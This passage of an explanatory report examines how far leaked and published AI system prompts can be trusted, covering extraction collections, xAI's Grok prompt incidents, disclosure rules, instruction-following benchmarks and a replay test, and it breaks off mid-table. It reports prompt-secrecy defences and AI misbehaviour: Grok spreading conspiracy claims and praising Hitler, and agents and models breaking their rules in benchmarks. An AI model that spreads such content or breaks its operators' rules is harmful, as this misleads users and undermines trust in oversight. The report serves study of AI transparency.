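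Length could explain most of the gap. Extracted prompts are about 6.6 times as long as published ones, so if both changed at the same rate, the extracted prompts would show about 6.6 times the turnover. That leaves a factor of about 1.7 to explain. Some of it may be real, since Anthropic may revise its tool instructions more often than its rules of behaviour. Some of it probably comes from how the prompts were captured and compared. If one volunteer had more tools switched on than another, an entire section would look new. If a 2,000-word section moved from the top of a prompt to the bottom, the comparison could count 4,000 words of change even though Anthropic had altered no instruction.

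The largest change in Pliny's series is from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which added 16,946 words and removed 9,959, a net gain of 6,987. Anthropic's published prompt grew by 859 words between the same two models. Over 10,000 of the added words concern tools, so the change is little evidence of whether Anthropic changed what Claude may discuss. Two captures of the same model's prompt can differ just as widely. Lin and colleagues found that copies of the GPT-5 prompt in two collections overlapped by only 26.1%, because volunteers had extracted them on different dates with different tools.

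Patsakis and colleagues therefore treat leaked histories as evidence that the record is unstable, not that the product changed. Suppose the prompt for a shop's AI assistant, captured in March, lacks the line "Do not mention X", where X is a competitor, and a May capture contains it. The shop may have added the line. But the person who made the March capture may have cut a section while tidying, or used a version of the assistant that had no instructions about competitors. If the March text includes the same section about competitors, word for word except for this line, an addition is the more likely explanation. If the whole section is missing, the two captures may cover different things.

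Leaks can also miss changes that companies reverse. xAI publishes prompts for Grok in a repository that dates every edit. Neumann and colleagues reproduce edits to the Ask Grok feature's prompt from July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted a line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a similar line. Someone who extracted the prompt on 8 July and again on 13 July would have noticed some rewording but missed the three days when the prompt had no such line.

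A dated official archive avoids these problems. Willison (2026) split Anthropic's published prompts into separate files and arranged them by publication date, so readers can see exactly what changed between Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. In the same post he described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, although xAI's repository seems to be at least a partial exception. For most companies, readers have only leaked prompts to compare.

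### Which products are missing

The 88 products in Lin and colleagues' audit consist of 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants, nine autonomous agents, five search tools and 12 specialised applications. The product list names no customer service or medical bot, although the audit opens with customer service assistants, coding agents, virtual doctors and companion chatbots. To show why prompts matter, it cites a customer service bot that invented a refund policy and a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1.

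Volunteers can most easily study products that anyone can open or install. They can't reach an assistant that a bank gives only to its staff unless an employee passes on the prompt. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may favour products whose prompts are easy to extract or whose users are technically minded. Better-protected products may be missing, and nobody knows whether their prompts treat users better or worse.

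The collections also cover few countries. Nearly all the products on Lin and colleagues' list come from American or Chinese companies, with a few from Europe, such as Mistral's Le Chat, and none from India, Japan or South Korea. Patsakis and colleagues found no substantial non-English file among their 407, although the Chinese company Tencent is one of the 62 vendors. Their set therefore cannot show how companies instruct assistants in Chinese, Hindi or Arabic.

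Counting companies also hides how much of the text comes from two of them. OpenAI accounts for 113 of the 407 files and Anthropic for 97, together just over half. Anthropic's prompts are also long. Patsakis and colleagues counted 6,192 mentions of harmful subjects in Anthropic's files, or 69 per 10,000 words, which implies about 900,000 words. The average lengths they give for each type of prompt imply about 1.66 million words in the whole set. Anthropic therefore supplied about 54% of the text, and the headline figure of 58% for tools reflects its prompts more than the industry's. Giving each company equal weight would be a fairer test of what is typical, although many of the 62 companies would then be represented by only one or two files.

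Neumann and colleagues' set is larger but even less balanced. Of its 1,309 prompts, 1,107 (85%) come from one folder of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. The researchers call their set indicative, not exhaustive, and analyse the custom GPTs separately. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), a news item from the researchers' own institute, describes the whole set as "1,309 real-world system prompts". Someone who reads only that might assume most of them came from commercial products.

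Such imbalances weaken several claims about the industry. Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine* uses about 250 files from Johnson's collection to report how much twelve AI labs' prompts have in common. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger protection for users is becoming an "industry-wide norm". Their evidence is that the number of protective instructions in three companies' chatbots grew from 26 to 81 at Anthropic, from 25 to 83 at OpenAI and from 5 to 21 at xAI. This trend may not apply to small companies, and the counts could also have risen because prompts got longer. The average prompt in their set grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025.

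A second figure is that 98.9% of the products contain at least one protective instruction, but this standard is easy to meet, since even an instruction to adapt the tone to the user while staying polite counts as protective. Only 23.9% of products had protective instructions in all eight of the areas that Lin and colleagues examined, and two thirds of those were general chatbots. The share of products with an instruction that works against users fell from 67% in early 2025 to 19% in the third quarter, then rose to 29%. Companies may have improved, but a change in which products volunteers captured could produce the same pattern. Coding assistants, for example, often have instructions to act without asking the user, so the share would be higher in a quarter with many coding assistants.

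The lines that attract attention are often the least typical. Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post drew attention to a real line in OpenAI's Codex that concerns one model's peculiar habit. It tells the model to avoid talking about goblins, trolls and raccoons unless necessary. According to RC Trust, OpenAI reportedly added it after users noticed that the system kept mentioning goblins.

As with company archives, a minimum count is a safer conclusion than a percentage. If the texts are accurate, at least 34 of the 88 products Lin and colleagues studied had an instruction against users' interests. That is 39%, but the figure applies to AI products in general only if those 88 resemble the rest.

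### Shared wording and independent decisions

Two companies may have the same rule because each decided it was necessary, or because one copied the other. Patsakis and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by measuring shared words and shared meaning separately. Copying was concentrated in a few pairs of prompts. RooCode, a coding assistant, shares 54% of its five-word sequences with Cline, which is expected because its developers built it from Cline's public code. Tencent's CodeBuddy shares 50%, and the sentence that introduces it is identical to Cline's except for the name.

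The three products count as three examples when the claim is about how many products have the rule, since users of all three may be subject to it. They don't show that three teams independently judged the rule necessary, because one team may have written it and the others may have kept it without much thought.

Prompts that are similar in meaning but share few words are better evidence of independent decisions. The prompts for the coding agents Devin and Amp scored 0.915 for similarity in meaning (where 1 means identical) but only 0.014 for word overlap. The prompts for Meta AI and ChatGPT were also very similar in meaning and had almost no wording in common. Patsakis and colleagues attribute much of this similarity to the products' similar jobs, because any coding assistant needs instructions about files, commands and tests. The similarity therefore shows what the job requires but little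 about the companies' attitudes.

The system prompts for Anthropic's browser extension and Perplexity's browser assistant share 40% of their five-word sequences and describe the same defences against hostile web pages in much the same order. One company may have paraphrased the other, or both may have followed a common convention. Patsakis and colleagues say the text is not enough to tell which happened.

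Companies can also take instructions from a shared template. According to Neumann and colleagues, some model providers advise business customers to have the models "respectfully decline" requests to reveal the system prompt. Patsakis and colleagues found at least one defence against manipulation in the prompts of 35 of the 62 companies, and in most of those 35 the only defence was an instruction not to disclose the prompt. Some of these companies may have decided on this themselves, while others may have copied the provider's advice. Counting every such instruction as evidence of a deliberate secrecy policy therefore probably overstates how many companies have one.

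### Why several copies are not several confirmations

Lin and colleagues checked whether their prompts were authentic by looking for the same product in other collections. They found a match for 50 of the 88, and measured the overlap between the two texts:

overlap = 2 × matching characters / (characters in the first text + characters in the second)

Twenty-two prompts overlapped by more than 70%, including eight that were at least 99% identical. The researchers concluded from the high overlap between independently maintained collections that nobody had fabricated the texts. For the 38 prompts without a match, they relied on the maintainers' own consistency tests.

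Low overlap doesn't show that a text is false. One Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters and another has 237,000, so they could overlap by at most 2 × 102 / (102 + 237), or 60%, even if the longer text contained every word of the shorter one. Lin and colleagues make the same point about differences in scope.

High overlap is harder to interpret, because volunteers copy from each other. *LLM system prompts* (forxhunter) describes itself as an automatically updated summary of the main GitHub collections, and *AI Prompt Leaks* (Sea-Grapes, 2025) describes itself as a backup in case other leaks go down. Two near-identical texts could come from two accurate extractions, or from one extraction that somebody pasted into a second collection along with its mistakes.

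The difference matters a lot. Suppose a reader gives a text a 50% chance of being accurate. Independent extractions match it 90% of the time if it is accurate and 5% of the time if it isn't. Finding a match would then raise the chance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. Now suppose that four in five apparent matches are simply copies, which agree whether or not the text is accurate:

chance of a match if accurate = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

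chance of a match if inaccurate = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81

chance that the text is accurate = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.81) ≈ 55%

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured how often volunteers copy. But if most matches were copies, a match that seemed almost conclusive would provide very little evidence.

Readers can look for traces of copying between collections. Neumann and colleagues found that some prompts contained details left over from the extraction, such as a username and the city where the user lived. If the same user's city appears in two collections, both texts come from the same chat. Identical typos or the same tidy headings would also suggest a shared source. Different dates, different tool lists and small differences in surrounding text make separate extractions more likely.

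The same caution applies to research papers. Lin and colleagues took 47 of their 88 prompts from Johnson's and Pliny's collections and x1xhlol's system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools, and the other two studies also used all three collections. The three papers therefore partly analysed the same files, so they could agree about a feature of prompts because of one volunteer's mistake. *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model's Responses*, an analysis by the French telecoms company Orange, uses one GitHub collection and notes that the extraction method is not clearly documented.

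### What tobacco researchers could compare

Tobacco historians had much better grounds for writing about "the industry" because Minnesota's lawsuit opened several manufacturers' files at once. Researchers could compare what staff at different companies wrote about the same subject in the same years. BAT withheld papers, which left gaps in the comparison, but the companies had at least faced the same lawsuit.

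Researchers could also read documents about the companies' joint lobbying bodies. Unlike similar memos or system prompts from two companies, these documents can show that companies agreed on a practice and who proposed it.

Collections of system prompts contain only the finished instructions. They don't show how Cline's wording reached Tencent, whether Perplexity's engineers had read Anthropic's prompt, or whether any company considered a rule and rejected it. Messages between engineers might answer those questions, but they would have to come from a lawsuit or an insider. Without those messages, a rule that appears in many prompts shows that many products had similar text, but we can only guess why.

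## Whether an instruction was in force, where and when

A rule that appears in many companies' prompts may still apply to very few conversations. Whether it is in force depends on the product, the users and the date. Many products run on several models, so a careful claim also names the model version. The claim "OpenAI tells ChatGPT not to answer homework questions" names the product but leaves out the users, the date and the model version.

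In July 2025 OpenAI released study mode, a ChatGPT feature that students can switch on to get guidance rather than finished answers. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes instructions for it that include "Don't answer homework questions". Willison got the same text in several ways, and OpenAI had announced that custom system instructions power the feature, so the text is very probably genuine. The instructions apply only when someone has chosen study mode. A reader who saw them without that context could wrongly report that ChatGPT refuses to help anyone with homework.

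### Why a genuine text may apply to few conversations

Software can add instructions during a conversation. In April 2026 OpenAI gave Codex CLI, its programming assistant, a command that keeps the program working until it judges that it has reached a goal or used up its budget. According to Willison, the feature seems to rely mainly on two extra prompts that Codex inserts at the end of a turn. A prompt captured at the start of a session would not include them, and someone who found them in the public source code might wrongly assume that the model receives them in every session.

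A company can also give a model different instructions in its own app than in the API that other firms use. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) compares xAI's published prompts for Grok 4. Only the chat prompt contained an instruction to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tries to force a partisan answer to a political question. Researchers who tested Grok's politics through the API would have studied a model without that instruction.

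Developers who send no system prompt can't assume that the model receives none. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer. A model can't learn today's date in training, so OpenAI must have supplied it. Willison then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the date in French, so two sets of instructions were in force at once. Another user extracted what looked like the hidden text, which set the default level of detail at 3 on a scale of 10 and let the developer's wishes override it. Willison thought the text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it. The date test is more reliable evidence than the extracted text, though it reveals much less about OpenAI's instructions.

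Companies also test changes on some users before deciding whether to adopt the changes. Suppose a company gives a new instruction to 5% of accounts. If ten volunteers capture the prompt from ten separate accounts, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none gets the new instruction. If 20 randomly chosen accounts all get it, one can be 95% confident that at least 86% of accounts have it, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Volunteers aren't a random sample, though, and 20 captures from one account count as only one account.

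Dates and model versions matter even for published prompts. Anthropic wrote in its prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 that Claude needn't apologise to people who insult it. The company added the same line to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 19 November 2025. An accurate October capture of the Sonnet 4.5 prompt would therefore lack the line.

A prompt extracted from one model may belong to another. In July 2025 a user obtained a prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok 4. Willison pointed out that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. This risk grows as volunteers post more prompts online.

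### Unsigned and unsent memos

A text may be a draft that the company never used, a problem familiar from the tobacco archives. An unsigned memo may be a draft that managers rejected, or the sender's copy of a letter that was signed and sent. Even an unsent memo can describe a real policy if managers had agreed on it in person. In either case, a researcher can look for a copy in the recipient's files, a reply, or a later document that carries out the proposal. The Minnesota files made this easier because a letter from one company to another could turn up in both companies' papers.

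Even a letter known to have arrived may not have changed anything. BAT staff put the heading "Privileged and Confidential" on memos, as a lawyer had advised in 1988, but they may have done so before then. A researcher would need to compare memos from before and after the letter to see whether it made a difference.

A prompt in leaked source code, like a memo without a reply, may never have been used. The best sign that the company used it is the same text coming out of the live product on an ordinary customer's account. Managers can follow a policy from an unsent memo, but a prompt can't affect a model's answers unless the model receives it. If an assistant behaves as an unused prompt would require, something else is the cause, probably training or a filter.

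### When a different model or interface answers

Because of routing, a prompt can be in force in a product without governing a particular answer. For example, when Anthropic's filters pass a Fable 5 request to a weaker Opus model, the answer comes from a model with a different published prompt. Users see a notice that another model has taken over, but they can't tell from it whether that model received its own prompt, the Fable 5 prompt or some other text.

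Filters trigger switches from Fable 5 to Opus on subjects such as malware, the same subjects a reader would ask about to check a safety rule in the prompt. Someone who sends Fable 5 a hundred dangerous requests and quotes its prompt to explain the refusals may mostly be describing Opus's behavior. Separating the answers that came with a notice of a switch from those that didn't helps a good deal, though it would have helped less while Anthropic's covert limits on AI research were in place.

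A similar dispute over the interface arose before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive.

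The objection is reasonable in principle, because Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to the API. But the company said only that safeguards *may* have been inactive, and the nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. If so, the interface can't explain most of Claude's errors. Separate error rates for each interface would make the dispute easier to settle, and the app's rate would matter more because voters are far more likely to use it. The date matters too, because Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

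### Grok in February, May and July 2025

Three times in 2025, xAI disowned instructions that had been in force in its chatbot Grok. In February, days after the release of Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation and read the reasoning it displayed. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Grok reported an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, which Musk owns, confirmed on 23 February that an employee had made the change and said xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

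The users' text and Babuschkin's confirmation together prove that the instruction was in force for some users at some point. They don't establish when it began or how many users it affected. Everything else rests on Babuschkin's word, including the claims that Musk was not involved and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, describes the change as unapproved.

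Two accounts of how that happened are hard to reconcile. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) relays a claim that a review missed the change before a larger update. In a post that was later deleted, Babuschkin wrote that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. The first account describes a careless review and the second describes no review, and outsiders could not check either. Babuschkin also presented the prompt's visibility as proof of openness, although the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. xAI did not start publishing Grok's prompts until May.

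Removing the line didn't permanently restore Grok's old answers. By April, Grok no longer named Musk or Trump as leading sources of misinformation, even when The Decoder rephrased the question, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. Either that statement was wrong or xAI had changed something else, such as the model's training.

On 14 May Grok's reply bot on X began answering questions about baseball and dogs with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that, at about 3:15 that morning, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

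That statement is more precise than anything xAI offered in February because it identifies the product and the starting time, but it describes the instruction without quoting it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) shows a version from Grok itself, which reportedly included an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Grok also cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll the next day. But Grok could have confabulated the text, and xAI didn't say whether the two incidents were connected.

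The claim that the change was "unauthorized" also depends on xAI's own account. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI did not disclose who had made the change. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, xAI also did not explain how someone without permission could alter the prompt unnoticed. The company promised stricter reviews, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub.

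The published prompt then misled people who relied on it. Over the weekend of 4 July xAI added two instructions to it. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The other was the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI deleted days later. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Willison guessed that the new lines had caused this, as many readers of the repository might have.

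xAI blamed other lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought retired instructions back into the bot on X, where they remained live for 16 hours. After experiments, the company identified three lines as the main culprits. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Willison searched for the first of these in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it.

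xAI admitted that instructions were in force that its public repository had never contained. The admission is credible because it embarrassed a company that had promised openness two months earlier. The claim that a code update revived the lines by accident is more convenient for xAI and has no outside support. On 12 July Musk stressed another cause, writing that hours of work on the system prompt had failed because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Experiments that remove an instruction could help weigh these explanations, but xAI's statement named the lines it blamed and gave no figures.

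### Which companies publish their prompts

xAI published a new prompt for the bot after the July episode and made further changes to Grok 4's prompts in public on 15 July. Willison urged it to update the repository automatically, because the manual process had failed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a nonprofit's safety ratings of AI companies, found that xAI was publishing regularly. By September 2026 that was no longer true. xAI's GitHub page then showed no update to the prompts after 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects that same month. Instructions that changed as often as Grok's did in July 2025 are unlikely to have stayed the same for almost ten months.

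Anthropic appears to be the only large AI company with a current archive of its chatbot's prompts. The 31 official prompts in Patsakis and colleagues' collection date from July 2024 to May 2026, or about one every three weeks across all models. Some models got a single version and others several. As of November 2025, Anthropic had published three each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

The picture differs for programming assistants, because several companies release the source code, prompts included.

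| Company | Consumer chatbot | Programming assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes dated prompts for its web and mobile apps | Keeps the code of Claude Code closed |
| xAI | Had not updated its published prompts for almost ten months in September 2026 | Publishes the code of Grok Build |
| OpenAI | Publishes no prompts | Publishes the code of Codex CLI |
| Google | Publishes no prompts | Publishes the code of Gemini CLI |

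The entries for OpenAI's and Google's chatbots are based on what Chan found in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute also found no published prompts from Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba in November 2025. Anthropic's archive doesn't cover the tool descriptions or the API. Chan presumes that the API supplies no system prompt of its own, but notes that Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses whether companies disclose the prompts they actually use, along with version histories and the reasons for the prompts' design. A prompt's text alone cannot meet this standard. With a version history but no reasons, readers can date a line but still have to guess why the company wrote it.

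### What laws and contracts require

The European Union and the US government both have rules that mention system prompts, but those rules direct disclosure to officials, not the public.

The EU's Code of Practice helps makers of general-purpose models comply with the EU AI Act. Under Measure 7.1, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the Code commit to sending the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they intend a model to behave and includes its system prompt, and to keeping it up to date. Signing is voluntary, since companies can show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

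The Code calls for "the system prompt", in the singular, but a model can have several. Chan argues that signatories must submit the prompts for all their own products that use the model. The report is meant to let the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards match the risks, and a single prompt could hide differences such as the one between Grok 4's chat and API versions. Chan doesn't think the duty extends to prompts that other firms write when they build on the model, because the provider can't foresee them. This is one researcher's interpretation, and the AI Office could adopt a narrower one.

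Chan also argues that submitted prompts must match those in use. Chan suggests the AI Office could check by asking the company, requesting records of how it prevents unauthorised changes, or comparing the submitted text with prompts that outsiders have extracted. Chan warns that extracted prompts may be unreliable, but a large difference would still give the Office a reason to question the company, and the Office, unlike volunteers, could demand answers.

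In the United States, the rules cover only what the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements the order. Agencies buying a language model must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. System prompts appear only in a second, optional list, alongside content filters and test results, for agencies that decide they need more information. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

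Lawfare criticised the guidance for letting vendors assess their own performance and for exempting existing contracts. The memo does tell agencies to add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them, but this is weaker than a deadline for all contracts.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a standard clause requiring contractors to provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. Such a description could fall well short of the full text. Contractors must also give advance notice of material changes to several listed items, including safety policies and content-moderation settings, but the list doesn't name system prompts. The clause excludes the department's management and operating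 contracts.

State laws focus on other documents. California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A safety framework describes how a company manages risk and need not include the instructions in force in any product.

### What to record with a captured prompt

Without a public archive, readers depend on the notes of whoever captured an instruction to know where and when it was in force. The example below describes an invented capture from the shop's assistant that includes the line "Do not mention X".

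| Record | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Date, time and time zone | 14 October 2026, 09:20 UTC | Treating an old or short-lived instruction as current |
| Product and interface | Assistant on the shop's website, not its app or API | Applying one interface's rules to another |
| Account type and settings | Signed-out visitor, web search on | Mistaking an optional mode for the default |
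| Region | Germany | Assuming that the rule applies worldwide |
| Model name | None shown, no notice of a switch | Attributing the text to the wrong model |
| Repetitions | Six new conversations, from three devices on two days | Mistaking one odd output, or one test group, for all users |

Time zones matter when dating an instruction. xAI said the May change began at 3:15 a.m. "PST", which is winter time, but California was on summer time, so the change may have begun at 4:15 a.m. local time. Region also matters because companies may adapt their products to local law. The US guidance invites agencies to ask vendors about changes made to comply with foreign regulations.

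A record like this supports only the claim that the shop's website gave this text to signed-out visitors in Germany on 14 October. Even repeated captures can miss a short-lived change. Someone who captures a prompt once a day has a 67% chance of catching an instruction that stays live for 16 hours, as xAI's retired lines did in July, and the chance falls to about 10% with weekly captures.

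## Whether a written instruction changed what the product did

An instruction can be genuine, complete and in force without changing what the product does, because the model may not follow it or may already behave as it requires. Medical researchers measured a similar gap, between what drug companies planned for a trial and what they later published, by comparing the two records.

### Trial plans and published trials

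Before a drug trial starts, its sponsors write a protocol that names the primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the drug works. Afterwards they write an internal research report and, usually, a journal article. The lawsuits over gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that Parke-Davis promoted for unapproved uses, made the internal documents available for many trials whose articles were already public. In *Outcome reporting in industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin for off-label use*, Vedula, Bero and colleagues (2009) checked 21 trials on migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain.

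Eight of the 21 trials never led to a published report, including all six on nociceptive pain (pain from injured tissue), according to *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*. For 12 of the others, the researchers could compare a publication with the internal documents. The published primary outcome differed from the planned one in eight of those 12, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. Of the 21 primary outcomes named in the protocols of the published trials, the publications left out six, downgraded four to secondary outcomes and kept 11 as primary. They also introduced 12 new primary outcomes.

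Switching outcomes matters because a trial measures many things, and some will look good by luck. If researchers test a drug that does nothing on five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. When the internal documents showed no significant benefit on the planned outcome, the trial either never got a full report or appeared with a different primary outcome.

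Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013), in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, found that in three of ten trials, the research report and the publication gave different numbers of randomised patients, meaning patients assigned by chance to one treatment or another. For one bipolar trial the report gave 42 and the article 25, so the article left out 40% of the patients. The other two differences are weaker evidence, because one was a single patient and the other involved a conference abstract with preliminary results. The documents also used "intention to treat" in six different senses, none of which was the accepted one, an analysis of every randomised patient.

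Comparisons like these support stronger conclusions than a quoted memo does. If a marketing manager wrote "we can't publish this result", the manager may have been joking, or a superior may have disagreed, and a reader would still have to find out what the company published. The difference between a protocol and an article is itself the finding, and it doesn't depend on anybody's tone. The researchers also counted the trials with no discrepancy, so they could report discrepancies in eight of 12 trials instead of one striking example.

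The comparison doesn't show why a discrepancy arose. Vedula and colleagues note that journals' space limits could explain some omissions, and that earlier research had found similar disagreements in trials without commercial funding. They also did not test whether the discrepancies changed the conclusions about gabapentin. Researchers did measure the effect for the antidepressant reboxetine, and found that the published data overstated its benefit over a placebo by up to 115%, according to *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, a review of how academics use unpublished trial reports.

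Pfizer, which owned Parke-Davis by then, denied trying to mislead doctors and said that the 2009 review derived from a report written for litigation, according to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*. The review did derive from a report that Kay Dickersin, who worked on both comparisons, had prepared for the plaintiffs' lawyers. That is a reason to check the counts, which anyone with the protocols and the articles can do. The people who ran the trials can also respond, as Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010) did in *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*, which replied to the review about their own trial on nerve-injury pain.

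Comparing a chatbot's system prompt with its answers is like comparing a study's protocol with its published article. A mismatch shows that the product didn't do what the company wrote, but a match is much less informative, because a shop's chatbot might not mention X even without the line "Do not mention X".

### How reliably models follow their instructions

For *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Mu, Lu and colleagues wrote 239 test messages for 14 system prompts based on real ones. Some messages fitted the prompt's rules and others conflicted with them. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the tests, its reasoning model o3-mini passed 83.3%, and DeepSeek V3 passed 50.2%. About half of the tests added a list of banned words, which is similar to "Do not mention X". When the researchers examined the effect of these lists on small Llama models, they found that the lists made the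 tests harder.

Mu and colleagues also added between one and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that" to the prompt of an adventure game. The pass rates of all five models they tested approached zero as the number of rules rose. Some decline is expected, because a model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently, would follow all 20 only 12% of the time. The real prompts in their collection had 5.1 checkable rules on average.

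Newer models follow system prompts more reliably. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security firm HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on cases where the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of these cases, compared with an average success rate of 96.6% when the user's request didn't conflict with the rule. In the conflicting cases, GPT 5.4 followed the system prompt 98.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and one Qwen model 60.4%.

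Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Limits on topics and opinions, including bans on discussing competitors, held in 93.8% of cases, but a ban on using any tool held in only 53.2%. "Do not mention X" is therefore among the rules that current models follow best, though this doesn't apply to every model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicting instructions about format and wording. Some favoured the system prompt, some the user, and for others it made no difference where the instruction appeared.

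The strongest models still break rules in other settings. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) counted violations by AI agents in a business setting. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models had the best results, with violations in 22 to 24% of their runs. The benchmark covers several classes of violation, so these figures don't show how often a model breaks any one rule. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

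A match between a rule and a model's behavior is weak evidence that the rule caused the behavior. *BMMS* (2026) tested models under pressure against rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of the hard constraints and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%. Two Claude models violated only 22.0% and 23.2%, although Anthropic had no part in writing the Model Spec. Someone who looked only at behavior might conclude that Claude had adopted OpenAI's rules.

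Showing that a written instruction changed a product's behaviour requires comparing that behaviour with and without the instruction. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared Claude models with and without the system prompts that Anthropic publishes, looking at unintended habits the models had picked up from their training data. The prompts greatly reduced these habits but did not remove them.

### Effects that nobody wrote down

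A system prompt can also change things it doesn't mention. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text. When a system message added requirements, accuracy on the underlying tasks fell by 30 to 70% for every model. For Claude Opus 4.7, it fell from 83.1 to 52.4.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, found that putting information about a user in the system prompt can have side effects on how a model describes people. They told six commercial models something about the user, such as that the user was a Christian, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. Each model then described 50 demographic groups, and a separate program scored how negative the descriptions were. The researchers measured how much each group's score varied with the user's identity. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average variation was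 0.335 larger when the identity was in the system prompt, while for GPT-4o mini there was practically no difference.

The models also ranked cases that had nothing to do with the user's identity, such as four patients waiting for an organ transplant. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in imitation slang and ranked the patients A, C, B, D. When the same information was in the user's message instead, the model answered in standard English and ranked them A, B, C, D.

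Part of the difference may come from wording rather than position, because the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity" and the user's message did not. Either way, a reader of the system prompt would not have predicted that it could change how the model ordered transplant patients.

### The replay test

Outsiders can estimate the effect of one line by asking the same questions with and without it. The test has five steps:

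1. Write the questions and the scoring rule before seeing any answers. For "Do not mention X", the questions should be ones where X would naturally come up, such as where else to buy a certain kettle.
2. Put each question to the product in a new conversation, and keep the same record as for a captured prompt.
3. Put the same questions to the same model through the API, with the whole captured prompt.
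4. Repeat this with the same prompt minus the one line. An empty prompt would be a poor comparison, since it removes the effects of all the other lines too.
5. Score every answer by the same rule, ideally without knowing which condition it came from.

Suppose a tester does this for the shop's assistant with 200 questions per condition. If p is the share of answers that mention X and n is the number of questions, then:

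standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Condition | Answers that mention X | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 24 of 200 | 12% | 2.3 points |
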